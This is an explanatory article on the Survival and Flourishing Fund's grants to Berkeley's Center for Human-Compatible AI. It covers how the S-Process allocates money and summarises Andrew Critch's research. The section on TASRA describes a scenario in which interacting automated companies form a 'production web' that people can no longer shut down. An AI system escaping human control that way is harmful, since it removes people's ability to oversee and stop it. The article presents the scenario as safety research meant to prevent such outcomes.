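# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley

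## The research center, the donor and how the fund decides

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 and leads it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, is one of its donors. He makes some of his donations on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications from charities and research groups, has a changing panel of outsiders evaluate them, and recommends grants to donors. Between late 2020 and 2023, SFF recommended about $3 million for CHAI, almost all of it Tallinn's money.

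### CHAI and its purpose

Russell was prominent in AI long before CHAI existed, as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's most widely used textbooks. Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the university's announcement of the center to August 29, 2016. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, provided the founding money, recommending $5,555,550 over five years. Its staff argued that a well-funded center at a major university would draw more researchers into AI safety and help make it a normal part of machine learning research. They also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed as focused as Russell on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

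CHAI's stated mission, as worded on EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is to give researchers the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". A beneficial system, in this sense, acts to achieve what people actually want, even though nobody can write those wants down completely in advance. "Provably" means that researchers try to show this mathematically from stated assumptions. They use, for example, assistance games, which are models in which a machine must serve a person's goals without being told what they are.

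Early on, Russell and seven collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan planned to pursue that aim by studying how a machine could infer people's values from text and video, and how it should handle objectives that contain vague terms such as "health" or "death". They also wanted to know what to do about inconsistent human preferences, and how to trade off one person's values against another's.

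Russell expected the center to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's founding grant came to about $1.1 million a year, and in 2016 its staff knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial money soon. Open Philanthropy later supplied much of the difference, and by June 2022 its support for CHAI had passed $17.1 million. SFF's recommendations therefore added to a budget that Open Philanthropy had largely funded.

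### Tallinn, BERI and the start of SFF

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa, and later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. According to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), he donates to organizations that tackle existential and catastrophic risk. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. His connection to Berkeley began when he became interested in AI safety. Nearly everyone who knew anything about the subject then lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, and he found collaborators there, as he recalled in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

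The amount Tallinn gives depends partly on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* sets out a giving policy and a commitment for 2020 to 2024, a period that covers every SFF grant to CHAI. The commitment for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100. Tallinn's donations that year funded $51 million in grants.

Before SFF existed, Tallinn gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that pays for staff, services and equipment for university research groups. Andrew Critch, who also worked at CHAI and later established SFF with Tallinn's support, founded BERI in 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) records an early grant of $14,838 to BERI and explains that BERI sits outside any university so that it can help several groups at once and move faster than a university.

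CHAI was among the first groups to benefit from BERI's help. In 2017, BERI hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first workshop because Berkeley's staff could not help at short notice and outside office hours. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer so that a student no longer had to maintain the center's website. In a funding proposal, BERI (2017) asked for $241,400 to pay contractors for CHAI over eighteen months, with a machine learning engineer at the top of the list, and $162,490 toward its own core costs.

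Open Philanthropy, not Tallinn, funded that proposal. It granted $403,890, exactly the two sums combined, because it believed universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2019) records a further $250,000 in January 2019 for engineers to work with CHAI, and in November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $705,000 over two years. The three grants total about $1.36 million.

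Tallinn's gift of about $5 million to BERI in December 2017 funded a separate program of grants to other organizations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on BERI's activity updates, lists the program's grants up to April 2018. The recipients were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but not CHAI. Some of Tallinn's money may still have reached CHAI indirectly, since EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* counts more than $7 million from Tallinn by July 2022 for BERI's general support and collaborations combined. But that total includes gifts made well after SFF's founding, and the page doesn't specify how much, if any, went to CHAI.

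SFF took over from this grant program. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand Tallinn's grantmaking to other teams, and SFF began that year with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It organizes applications and evaluations, and donors decide where their money goes. Tallinn's published priorities guide the evaluators but don't bind them. SFF's first round under its present method, at the end of 2019, produced no grant to CHAI, according to its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The fund has since grown a great deal and expects donors to distribute $63.64 million through its 2026 Main Round.

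### How a round sets an amount

SFF chooses grants through the S-Process, or "Simulation Process", so named because the participants simulate many ways of delegating the decision. It calls the evaluators "Recommenders" and the donors "Funders". SFF describes the process most fully in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Much of the practical detail comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a Recommender in the second half of 2021 and later published a long, critical account of the experience.

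In that round Tallinn picked the candidates for Recommender. He looked for a variety of views and a mix of newcomers and people who had served before, and left part of the final selection to chance. After organizations applied, the Recommenders looked through the list of applicants, declared their conflicts of interest, and voted on how to treat each conflict. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but only the others could give it money, which they often did.

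Each Recommender then drew up a marginal value function for each applicant, showing how much good the Recommender expected each further dollar to do. In 2021 the software built this function from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would do no more good, and the amount of bend in the curve between them, which could never rise. With no bend, the curve is a straight line, and dollar number *x* has value *v*(1 − *x*/*L*), where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *L* is the number of the last useful dollar. For an applicant that could use $1 million, the 500,000th dollar is then worth half as much as the first. Recommenders also scored an imaginary applicant, "hold", which stood for keeping the money until a later round.

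Mowshowitz noticed that this arithmetic rewards applicants who ask for a lot. Suppose an organization can make good use of $200,000. If a Recommender enters $200,000 as the point where more money stops being useful, the last few thousand dollars score close to zero and will probably go to another applicant. If the organization also describes what it would do with $400,000, and the Recommender enters that figure instead, its 200,000th dollar still scores half as much as its first. A Recommender can correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought the corrections in his round were much too small.

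After the first scoring, the Recommenders meet to discuss the applications. They choose topics by approval voting, so each can back as many as they like, and the software highlights where their scores differ most. Mowshowitz's round had four meetings, each hours long, as well as private conversations and calls with applicants. The Recommenders kept revising their scores until late in the last meeting.

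An algorithm then simulates distributing the money. It goes from one Recommender to the next, each time assigning a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant whose next dollar ranks highest on that Recommender's schedule. Applicants move further down every Recommender's schedule as they are assigned money, no matter which Recommender assigned it.

Funders decide how much money each Recommender gets to direct, using their own value functions to express how much they want to defer to each one and how quickly that deference declines as the sums grow. In 2021 the Recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least. Funders can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not endorse.

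Some applicants receive money before the round ends, as a Speculation Grant. Tallinn gives a number of people budgets for these grants; the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had $200,000 to direct. In the 2023 round, SFF normally deducted this advance from the final recommendation. The AI Objectives Institute had an advance of $140,000 and a recommendation of $492,000, so SFF had $352,000 left to pay. If the advance was larger than the recommendation, the advance became the total grant. The Centre for the Governance of AI had an advance of $315,000 and a recommendation of $116,000, so it was due to receive $315,000 in total.

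Several of these rules were new. The 2020 round used a spreadsheet, which an app had replaced by 2023, and its published results include no Speculation Grants. The bigger change was in how Recommenders could dissent. Under the rules in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), any one Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. A Funder could still make the grant, but it would be left off the round's list, so the 2020 list may be incomplete. In Mowshowitz's round, the Recommenders voted unanimously to give up the veto, because anyone who had it and didn't use it would seem to approve of every grant on the list. By 2023, a Recommender could instead have SFF mark a grant with an asterisk to show public disagreement. Nobody did so in the early 2023 round.

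### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than a real round. Two Recommenders, A and B, have $300,000 to give in steps of $100,000, and there are two applicants, a research center and a rival. The table shows how much each Recommender values each successive step.

| | Center: 1st, 2nd, 3rd step | Rival: 1st, 2nd, 3rd step |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 1 |
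| Recommender B | 3, 1, 0 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Average | 6.5, 3.5, 1 | 7.5, 4.5, 1.5 |

Suppose the turns go A, B, A. A gives the first $100,000 to the center, because A rates the center's first step at 10 and the rival's at 7. B gives the next $100,000 to the rival, because B rates the rival's first step at 8 and the center's second step at 1. A gives the last $100,000 to the center, because A rates the center's second step at 6 and the rival's at 5. The center ends with $200,000 and the rival with $100,000.

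Averaging the scores reverses the split. The three highest averages are 7.5 for the rival, 6.5 for the center and 4.5 for the rival again, so the rival gets $200,000 and the center $100,000. B's low opinion of the center lowers the center's average, whereas under turn-taking it doesn't affect how A uses its own turns.

Part of the difference comes from A having two of the three turns, the kind of advantage a Funder gives by trusting one Recommender more. With the order B, A, B, the center would get only $100,000. But even without an extra turn for A, the center does better than it would from the averages. If A and B have equal shares and alternate in steps of $1,000, as the real algorithm does, the applicants get $150,000 each. This is what SFF means when it writes that the process favors things "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited about.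 SFF adds that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

### The case against letting one enthusiast decide

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the design invites what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group ends up doing whatever its most enthusiastic member favors, even if everyone else thinks it harmful. Six people shared the decisions in his round, and one of them could have funded a project that most considered damaging. The scores made this worse because they could not go below zero. In the invented example, B's 0 for the center's third step could mean that the money would be wasted or that it would do serious damage, and the algorithm treats both the same.

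The best reply is that the alternative, averaging, makes sense only if one person's 10 means the same as another's, and Mowshowitz concedes that different Recommenders' numbers have no clear relation to each other. If A had multiplied every score by four, A's preferences would be unchanged, but averaging would give the center $200,000 instead of $100,000. Turn-taking gives the same result either way, because it compares each Recommender's scores only with that Recommender's other scores. Mowshowitz also believes that society generally leans too far toward prohibition and central planning, and he has some sympathy for a system that lets people act without everyone's permission.

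Recommenders did restrain one another. Several organizations that one of them had first wanted to fund dropped out after others argued that they were harmful, and the group could fall back on an informal ultimatum in an extreme case. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on Recommenders cooperating, and the formula does not enforce it. Mowshowitz proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that the others could see. He also suggested first funding whatever most Recommenders would have funded on their own, so that nobody had to use up a personal share on a choice everyone supported. Neither change would require averaging, so the objection about harm stands even if the case against averages is right.

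Mowshowitz also thought the $9.6 million that the Recommenders allocated was close to too much. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a notice for applicants, had put the likely total for the round at $8 million to $12 million. He wrote that any one Recommender in control of the whole sum would have handed back a substantial part of it for lack of good uses. Recommenders mostly asked whether an applicant was good enough, and if it was, the size of its grant depended heavily on how much it could plausibly spend. A large grant could therefore reflect the applicant's large budget as much as the Recommenders' high opinion of it.

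Recommenders also had little time. Usually only one of them looked into an applicant, for a few hours at most, and many applicants were not investigated at all. Recommenders therefore relied on existing reputations, which favored groups that they or their friends already knew. Mowshowitz thought some six- and seven-figure grants had remarkably little basis. He proposed hiring assistants to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders began. He later served as a Recommender again, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

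## The grants round by round and their two routes to Berkeley

CHAI appears in five Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rounds, the first in late 2020 and the last in early 2023. The table follows SFF's running list of recommendations, which labels the halves of each year H1 and H2. The receiving charity is the organization that takes the money, and it is often different from the group the donor wants to help.

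| Round | Donor | Named grantee | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $779,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| 2021-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | Dr. Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| 2021-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $248,000 | BERI |
| 2021-H2 | Jed McCaleb | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $250,000 | BERI |
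| 2022-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $168,000 | BERI |
| 2023-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $631,000, including a $150,000 Speculation Grant | BERI |
| Total | | | $2,974,000 | |

Tallinn gave $2,724,000 of the total, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who co-founded Ripple and Stellar, gave the other $250,000. In the first two of these rounds, SFF directed $1,677,000 to the UC Berkeley Foundation, the charity that receives private gifts on the university's behalf. In the other three, it directed $1,297,000 to BERI.

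Only the 2020 grant supported CHAI as a whole through the university. It was the largest grant in its round and made up 29% of the $2,705,000 that SFF recommended that Tallinn give in that half-year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the next grant's purpose as general support of Critch, so it was for one researcher's work, not the whole center. Excluding this grant, the total for CHAI is $2,076,000.

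McCaleb's contribution was his only grant in its round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and the largest under his name on SFF's running list. The smallest sum for CHAI, $168,000, came a year later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists advances to six applicants in that round but none to the BERI-CHAI collaboration, so all of it was still to be paid when the round closed. In early 2023 the collaboration did have an advance of $150,000, which counts toward the $631,000 and left $481,000 to pay.

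### Figures that disagree

On December 20, 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that SFF had donated $799,000 to it through the UC Berkeley Foundation, $20,000 more than the amount on SFF's list. The two figures differ by a single digit, so one may be a typo. Tallinn may instead have added money to cover a charge on the gift, since deducting 2.5% from $799,000 leaves $779,025, almost exactly what SFF recommended. However, neither organization mentions a charge in its announcement. The gap is less than 1% of the total.

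A larger disagreement concerns a separate $247,000 that Tallinn gave BERI in the same round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed it as general support for BERI, without naming CHAI, while CHAI said BERI would use it for its collaboration with CHAI. SFF's label may have been deliberate, because earlier that year it had used a narrower one for $20,000 toward BERI's work with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both descriptions may still be correct, because general support lets a charity choose how to spend the money, and BERI could have chosen to spend all of it on CHAI.

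Including the $247,000 raises the total to $3,221,000 and BERI's part of it to $1,544,000, or 48%. The lower total of $2,974,000 includes only grants that SFF itself tied to CHAI, so it is the safer figure for what SFF recommended for CHAI. The higher total is probably closer to the amount that benefited the center.

The EA Forum gives a much lower total, crediting SFF with nearly $780,000 for CHAI as of June 2022, which matches the 2020 grant alone. By then SFF had also recommended $898,000 for Critch and $498,000 for the BERI-CHAI collaboration, so that total omits $1,396,000. Searching SFF's list for the center's full name leads to the same mistake, because the later entries use only the abbreviation.

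The donor of the last grant is also slightly uncertain. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile that draws on American tax filings, lists a $365,000 grant under 2024 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to BERI, with the stated purpose of supporting BERI's collaboration with CHAI. FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, was one of two Funders in SFF's early 2023 round, and SFF did not break down that round's grants by Funder when it announced the results. FLI may therefore have paid part of the $631,000. If so, the total stays the same but Tallinn's share falls to $2,359,000. If FLI's grant was separate, CHAI had another $365,000 that does not count toward SFF's total.

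SFF's running list supports the second reading because it gives Tallinn as the source of the entire $631,000. The list does separate the two donors in the following round, where it shows $162,000 from FLI and $179,000 from Tallinn for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. But SFF's announcement for early 2023 includes $460,000 for a research fellowship program called PIBBSS, and the running list has no such entry for that round, so the attribution to Tallinn is likely but not certain.

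### Recommendations and payments

All of SFF's amounts are recommendations. With each of the five rounds, it warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow for the donors to complete. SFF doesn't use its running list to record payments, so the list can't confirm that a grant was made. For example, it still shows the early 2023 recommendation for the Centre for the Governance of AI, not the larger advance that replaced it. SFF also revises entries, and now lists $150,000 for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser, after announcing $200,000 in late 2022. The CHAI amounts are the same in the announcements and the running list.

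The evidence of payment is best for 2020. CHAI's announcement that December described a completed donation and named the UC Berkeley Foundation as the recipient. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* is consistent with this. It reports $4.3 million of grants that year, mostly through SFF's rounds, which is enough to cover the $3,625,000 that SFF's two 2020 rounds had recommended under Tallinn's name and leave room for other gifts. However, the overview does not single out CHAI, and its total would look much the same if one or two smaller grants had not been paid.

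Tax filings are of limited use in tracing BERI's original donors. The largest grants listed for 2024 on Grantable's profile of BERI came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($1,514,060), the National Philanthropic Trust ($1,113,000) and Vanguard Charitable ($762,650). All three manage donor-advised funds, accounts in which a charity legally owns the money and the original donor advises on where it goes, so the filings list the charity but not the donor. The stated purposes, "Public Safety" for the largest grant and "Education" for the next, don't help identify the donor either. SFF used a donor-advised fund for some of its own early grants, so money it recommended could reach BERI under another organization's name.

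BERI publishes its own donor list, designed to show who supports it even if that makes the list less technically accurate. The list doesn't always give the legal donor's full corporate name. This makes it better than a tax form for identifying the person behind a gift, but harder to match with the filings.

### Through the university or around it

A donor to a university foundation can restrict a gift to a purpose, such as CHAI or Critch's research, but doesn't contract for particular results. The university spends the money under its own rules for hiring and buying. This suits salaries and student support, which a university is already set up to handle. It also keeps the researchers at the university, whose reputation and students had attracted CHAI's first large funder.

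The disadvantages are cost and speed. Universities commonly keep a percentage of gifts for administration, and they usually charge much more in overhead on research contracts. A modest charge of 2.5% would account for the difference between CHAI's figure and SFF's. SFF's entries for CHAI do not mention overhead, but in 2024 SFF recommended $4 million for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and allowed it to spend some of the money on related overhead.

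BERI is outside the university, so it can hire people and buy equipment for CHAI without following Berkeley's procedures. Open Philanthropy described these services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels" when it gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024. It also gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator to help run the cluster. If the money had gone to the university, CHAI would have had to make those purchases and that hire through Berkeley's purchasing and personnel offices.

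BERI helps university groups free of charge, according to the EA Forum, so donors have to cover its staff costs. In its 2017 proposal for CHAI, core costs made up 40% of the request. General support is the natural way to pay these costs, which is one reason the whole $247,000 from 2020 may not count as money for CHAI. CHAI also receives much of the value of a grant to the BERI-CHAI collaboration as other people's work, or as equipment and services that BERI has paid for, rather than as cash in its university account.

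### The grants beside Open Philanthropy's

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a much larger supporter. Its direct grants to the university for CHAI were $5,555,550, reported in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, and a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training.

Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI through BERI. Its three grants in 2017 and 2019 totaled about $1.36 million. It later funded the computing cluster, and then made a two-year grant of $500,000, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*, for interns' stipends, software and computing. The table lists these grants beside SFF's recommendations, excluding the disputed $247,000.

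| | To the university for CHAI | To BERI for CHAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $17,510,796 | $2,985,050 | $20,495,846 |
| SFF's donors | $1,677,000 | $1,297,000 | $2,974,000 |

Open Philanthropy's total is almost seven times SFF's, and what it gave through BERI alone slightly exceeds everything SFF recommended by both routes. (The BERI column includes the core costs in BERI's 2017 request.) But SFF's donors relied more heavily on BERI, which was due to receive 44% of their money for CHAI, compared with 15% of Open Philanthropy's.

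The totals cover different periods, and the gap between them is narrower per year. SFF's recommendations average about $990,000 a year over three years, while the renewal averages about $2.4 million a year. During those three years, SFF recommended about 40% as much as the renewal provided, a substantial addition for a second funder. Other donors gave far less. EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), for instance, records $75,000 to CHAI for a research engineer, and BERI raised just over $46,000 on Giving Tuesday that December, from all its donors and for all its work.

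It is harder to judge how much CHAI needed the addition. The center spent about $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending well below what it had planned. SFF recommended $1,396,000 for CHAI in 2021, more than the center spent that year. By the end of 2021, CHAI had around $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at the spending rate it then expected.

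Those figures weaken the case for giving CHAI more unrestricted money after 2020, but they are a weaker argument against the grants SFF recommended, because none of those later grants was for CHAI's general budget. One was for Critch, and the rest were for services through BERI. A large balance at the university does little to help a center that wants to hire someone in a week. Open Philanthropy was also still paying BERI for CHAI's engineers, computers and interns, so it evidently thought the university's money was not a full substitute.

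### After early 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to CHAI in the second half of 2023 or in any round of 2024, 2025 or 2026. The 2024 rounds include a special one for hardware that could help enforce rules on AI chips, and a separate series of grants from SFF's Initiative Committee. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, joined Tallinn as a donor. SFF notes that the list may omit its most recent recommendations, but that is unlikely to explain three years without a listed grant to CHAI.

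CHAI's current absence from SFF's rounds is much longer than its earlier ones. It was absent from both rounds in 2019 and from the first halves of 2020 and 2022, but it returned in the next round after the 2022 gap.

SFF later recommended three grants directly to the university, with its governing body, the Regents, as the receiving charity rather than the UC Berkeley Foundation or BERI. In 2024, it recommended $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a professor there. In 2026, it recommended $297,000 for a project called HealthcareAI and $15,000 for a workshop on AI and public feedback. Tallinn was the funder for all three grants, totaling $677,000.

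None of these entries names CHAI, and a Berkeley address is not enough to count them as grants to the center, because the university has many AI researchers outside it. Pierson's grant is the same amount as the FLI grant to BERI, but the donor and recipient are different.

SFF's list includes only the applicants it recommends and gives no reasons. CHAI may have stopped applying, or it may have applied without success. When a reader asked why the Longevity Research Institute, which SFF had supported in 2019, no longer received grants, Tallinn replied that he believed it hadn't applied to the more recent rounds. The same could be true of CHAI, which had a large multi-year grant from another funder.

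Competition is another possible reason. In his overview of 2024, Tallinn described SFF's money as "ridiculously contested" and mentioned an experiment to encourage applicants to raise funds more widely. SFF now offers some applicants matching pledges, which it pays only if they raise outside money. These conditions would have made a repeat grant harder to win, though they explain the first missing round, in late 2023, less well than the later ones.

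BERI's standing with SFF doesn't explain this well. SFF recommended general support for BERI in late 2023, in 2024 and again in 2026, when the two donors' amounts totaled $549,000. It also kept funding BERI's partnership with another Berkeley group, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, with $141,000 in 2025 and $57,000 in 2026. BERI could have spent some of its general support on CHAI, but SFF did not require it to.

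Open Philanthropy's renewal is the most likely large source of CHAI's money in 2026. Open Philanthropy must have made that grant by June 2022, because its support could not otherwise have passed $17.1 million by then. The grant's five years would therefore end by mid-2027, and perhaps much earlier, unless the two sides agreed on an extension. Open Philanthropy was still adjusting the amount in April 2024, after CHAI had stopped appearing on SFF's list.

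## Andrew Critch's grant, the research it supported and the conflict of interest

In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended $898,000 for Andrew Critch. He is the only researcher named in any of SFF's grants for CHAI, so this grant is the easiest to trace from the donor to published research. It also raises a conflict of interest, because Critch had established SFF and helped design the process it used to recommend the money.

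### Critch's career and the grant

Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biography of him, he also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was a full-time research scientist at CHAI.

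In its *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of March 13 and expected donors to pay out $9 million to $10 million that June. Critch's grant was the fifth largest in the round. The fourth largest, $1 million, was for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge. Krueger had written a research agenda with Critch the year before.

The $898,000 equals about 72% of what the center spent in 2021, so it probably had to last several years or pay for people besides Critch. Under its current rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't ask for reports after it recommends a grant and generally doesn't track what recipients do, although the organization that pays the money may set its own requirements. Critch's published work is therefore the best public evidence of what the grant achieved.

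### Many people and many machines

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how technical research could reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction. It describes 29 research directions and possible harmful side effects of each, but does not argue that extinction is likely.

Most technical work on AI safety had dealt with one person giving a task to one AI system, which Critch and Krueger call "single/single delegation". They expected this to turn quickly into "multi/multi delegation", in which many people rely on many systems. Once someone can make a powerful system do what one person wants, other people will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors have good reason to build their own systems.

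Systems that each obey their owners can still do great damage through the way they react to one another. On May 6, 2010, interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms took more than $1 trillion off the value of American stocks within minutes, though people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Krueger also imagine half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power, even though everyone would still be pursuing their own goals.

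The opposing view is that people with obedient AI systems could solve these problems through ordinary politics. As evidence, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. They don't predict which view will prove right, but they recommend working on multi/multi delegation before the world needs it. The two examples support that advice, because even a fast treaty took 14 years, which is far too long to respond to a crash that takes minutes.

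### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Their last research direction concerns how people could keep a role in an economy of machines that can rely on one another because they can inspect one another's code. Machines can't inspect a person's mind in the same way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies how machines that can read one another's code interact, a subject it calls open-source game theory.

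Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who choose independently and play only once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

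In one version of the game, each player is a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else. But this rule is fragile, because the program also defects against an equally cooperative program with slightly different code.

Critch and colleagues instead study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it never ends up with 0.

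When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

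The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. Here *P* is the statement that both programs cooperate. The code guarantees the "if" statement, because a program that finds a proof of cooperation will cooperate. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, then both programs cooperate". A standard theorem guarantees that such a self-referring sentence exists.
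2. Suppose *S* has a proof. The programs can check that proof, so they can also prove that *S* has one. Together with *S* itself, this gives them a proof that both will cooperate.
3. A proof that both will cooperate makes both cooperate, because of how their code works. So if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what *S* means, so this reasoning is a proof of *S*.
4. *S* therefore has a proof, and it follows from *S* that both programs cooperate.

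The argument assumes only, in its second step, that *S* has a proof, and by the end it no longer depends on that assumption. It never assumes that the programs cooperate, so it isn't circular, although it looks that way. The ordinary theorem ignores the length of proofs, so Critch had published a version in 2019 that keeps track of it. That version shows that the whole argument fits within *k* characters when *k* is large. The two programs then each get 2 from a single game, without a contract or anyone to enforce it.

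### Where the result breaks down

The same logic can lead to mutual defection. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When this program, which seems more generous than DUPOC, meets its own copy, the four steps still work with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Each program finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect and get 1.

DUPOC also defects against a cooperative program if that program's code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyze, and it gets 3 while the other program gets 0. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because DUPOC rewards programs that are easy to understand. But Critch and Krueger had raised the same danger for people, who might be trustworthy but unable to prove it to a machine.

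Speed is a serious practical obstacle because the paper's sample code tries every possible string of text in alphabetical order. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10<sup>100</sup> strings of just 50 characters. Designers could avoid the search by having both programs try the right proof first, but they would have to agree on more details in advance. Critch and colleagues left open how to build a version that runs on an ordinary computer, how large *k* must be, and what happens when DUPOC meets the more generous-looking program.

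They hope the idea will also apply to human institutions. Two organizations could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the signed statement would be enough to make them do so. This is much less secure than the result for programs, because an organization, unlike a program, can depart from its written rules. The theorem allows for some unreliability. If each program cooperates with a probability of 90% after finding its proof, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But each side needs good grounds for believing the 90% figure, and inspecting an organization may not provide them.

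### Sorting risks by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) returned to the wider problem of harm from many interacting systems. It classified the ways AI could harm society as a whole, using a series of yes-or-no questions about who created the technology, what they expected and whether they meant to do harm. The questions assign every case to one of six types.

| Type | Who is accountable | Example |
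|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for creating the technology | The 2010 stock market crash |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust one another |
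| Willful indifference | The creators expected harm but did not intend it | A company keeps a profitable system despite its employees' warnings |
| Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intended harm | Criminals refit delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponization | Creators acting for a government intended harm | Armies use drones for mass killing |

Critch and Russell focus most on diffusion of responsibility. In one of their stories, companies adopt software that automates management, and competition forces nearly all of them to replace their remaining staff. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Living standards rise at first, so people can't agree on when to stop. By the time the companies are using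 up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

A law against building a dangerous system wouldn't prevent this, because no single company built one. Critch and Russell therefore propose regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and whether people could still shut them down.

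This work broadens Russell's approach. In a 2019 book, he modeled humanity and its machines as one person and one machine, the simplest setting for an assistance game. In 2023, he and Critch wrote that this view "is not enough" for safety.

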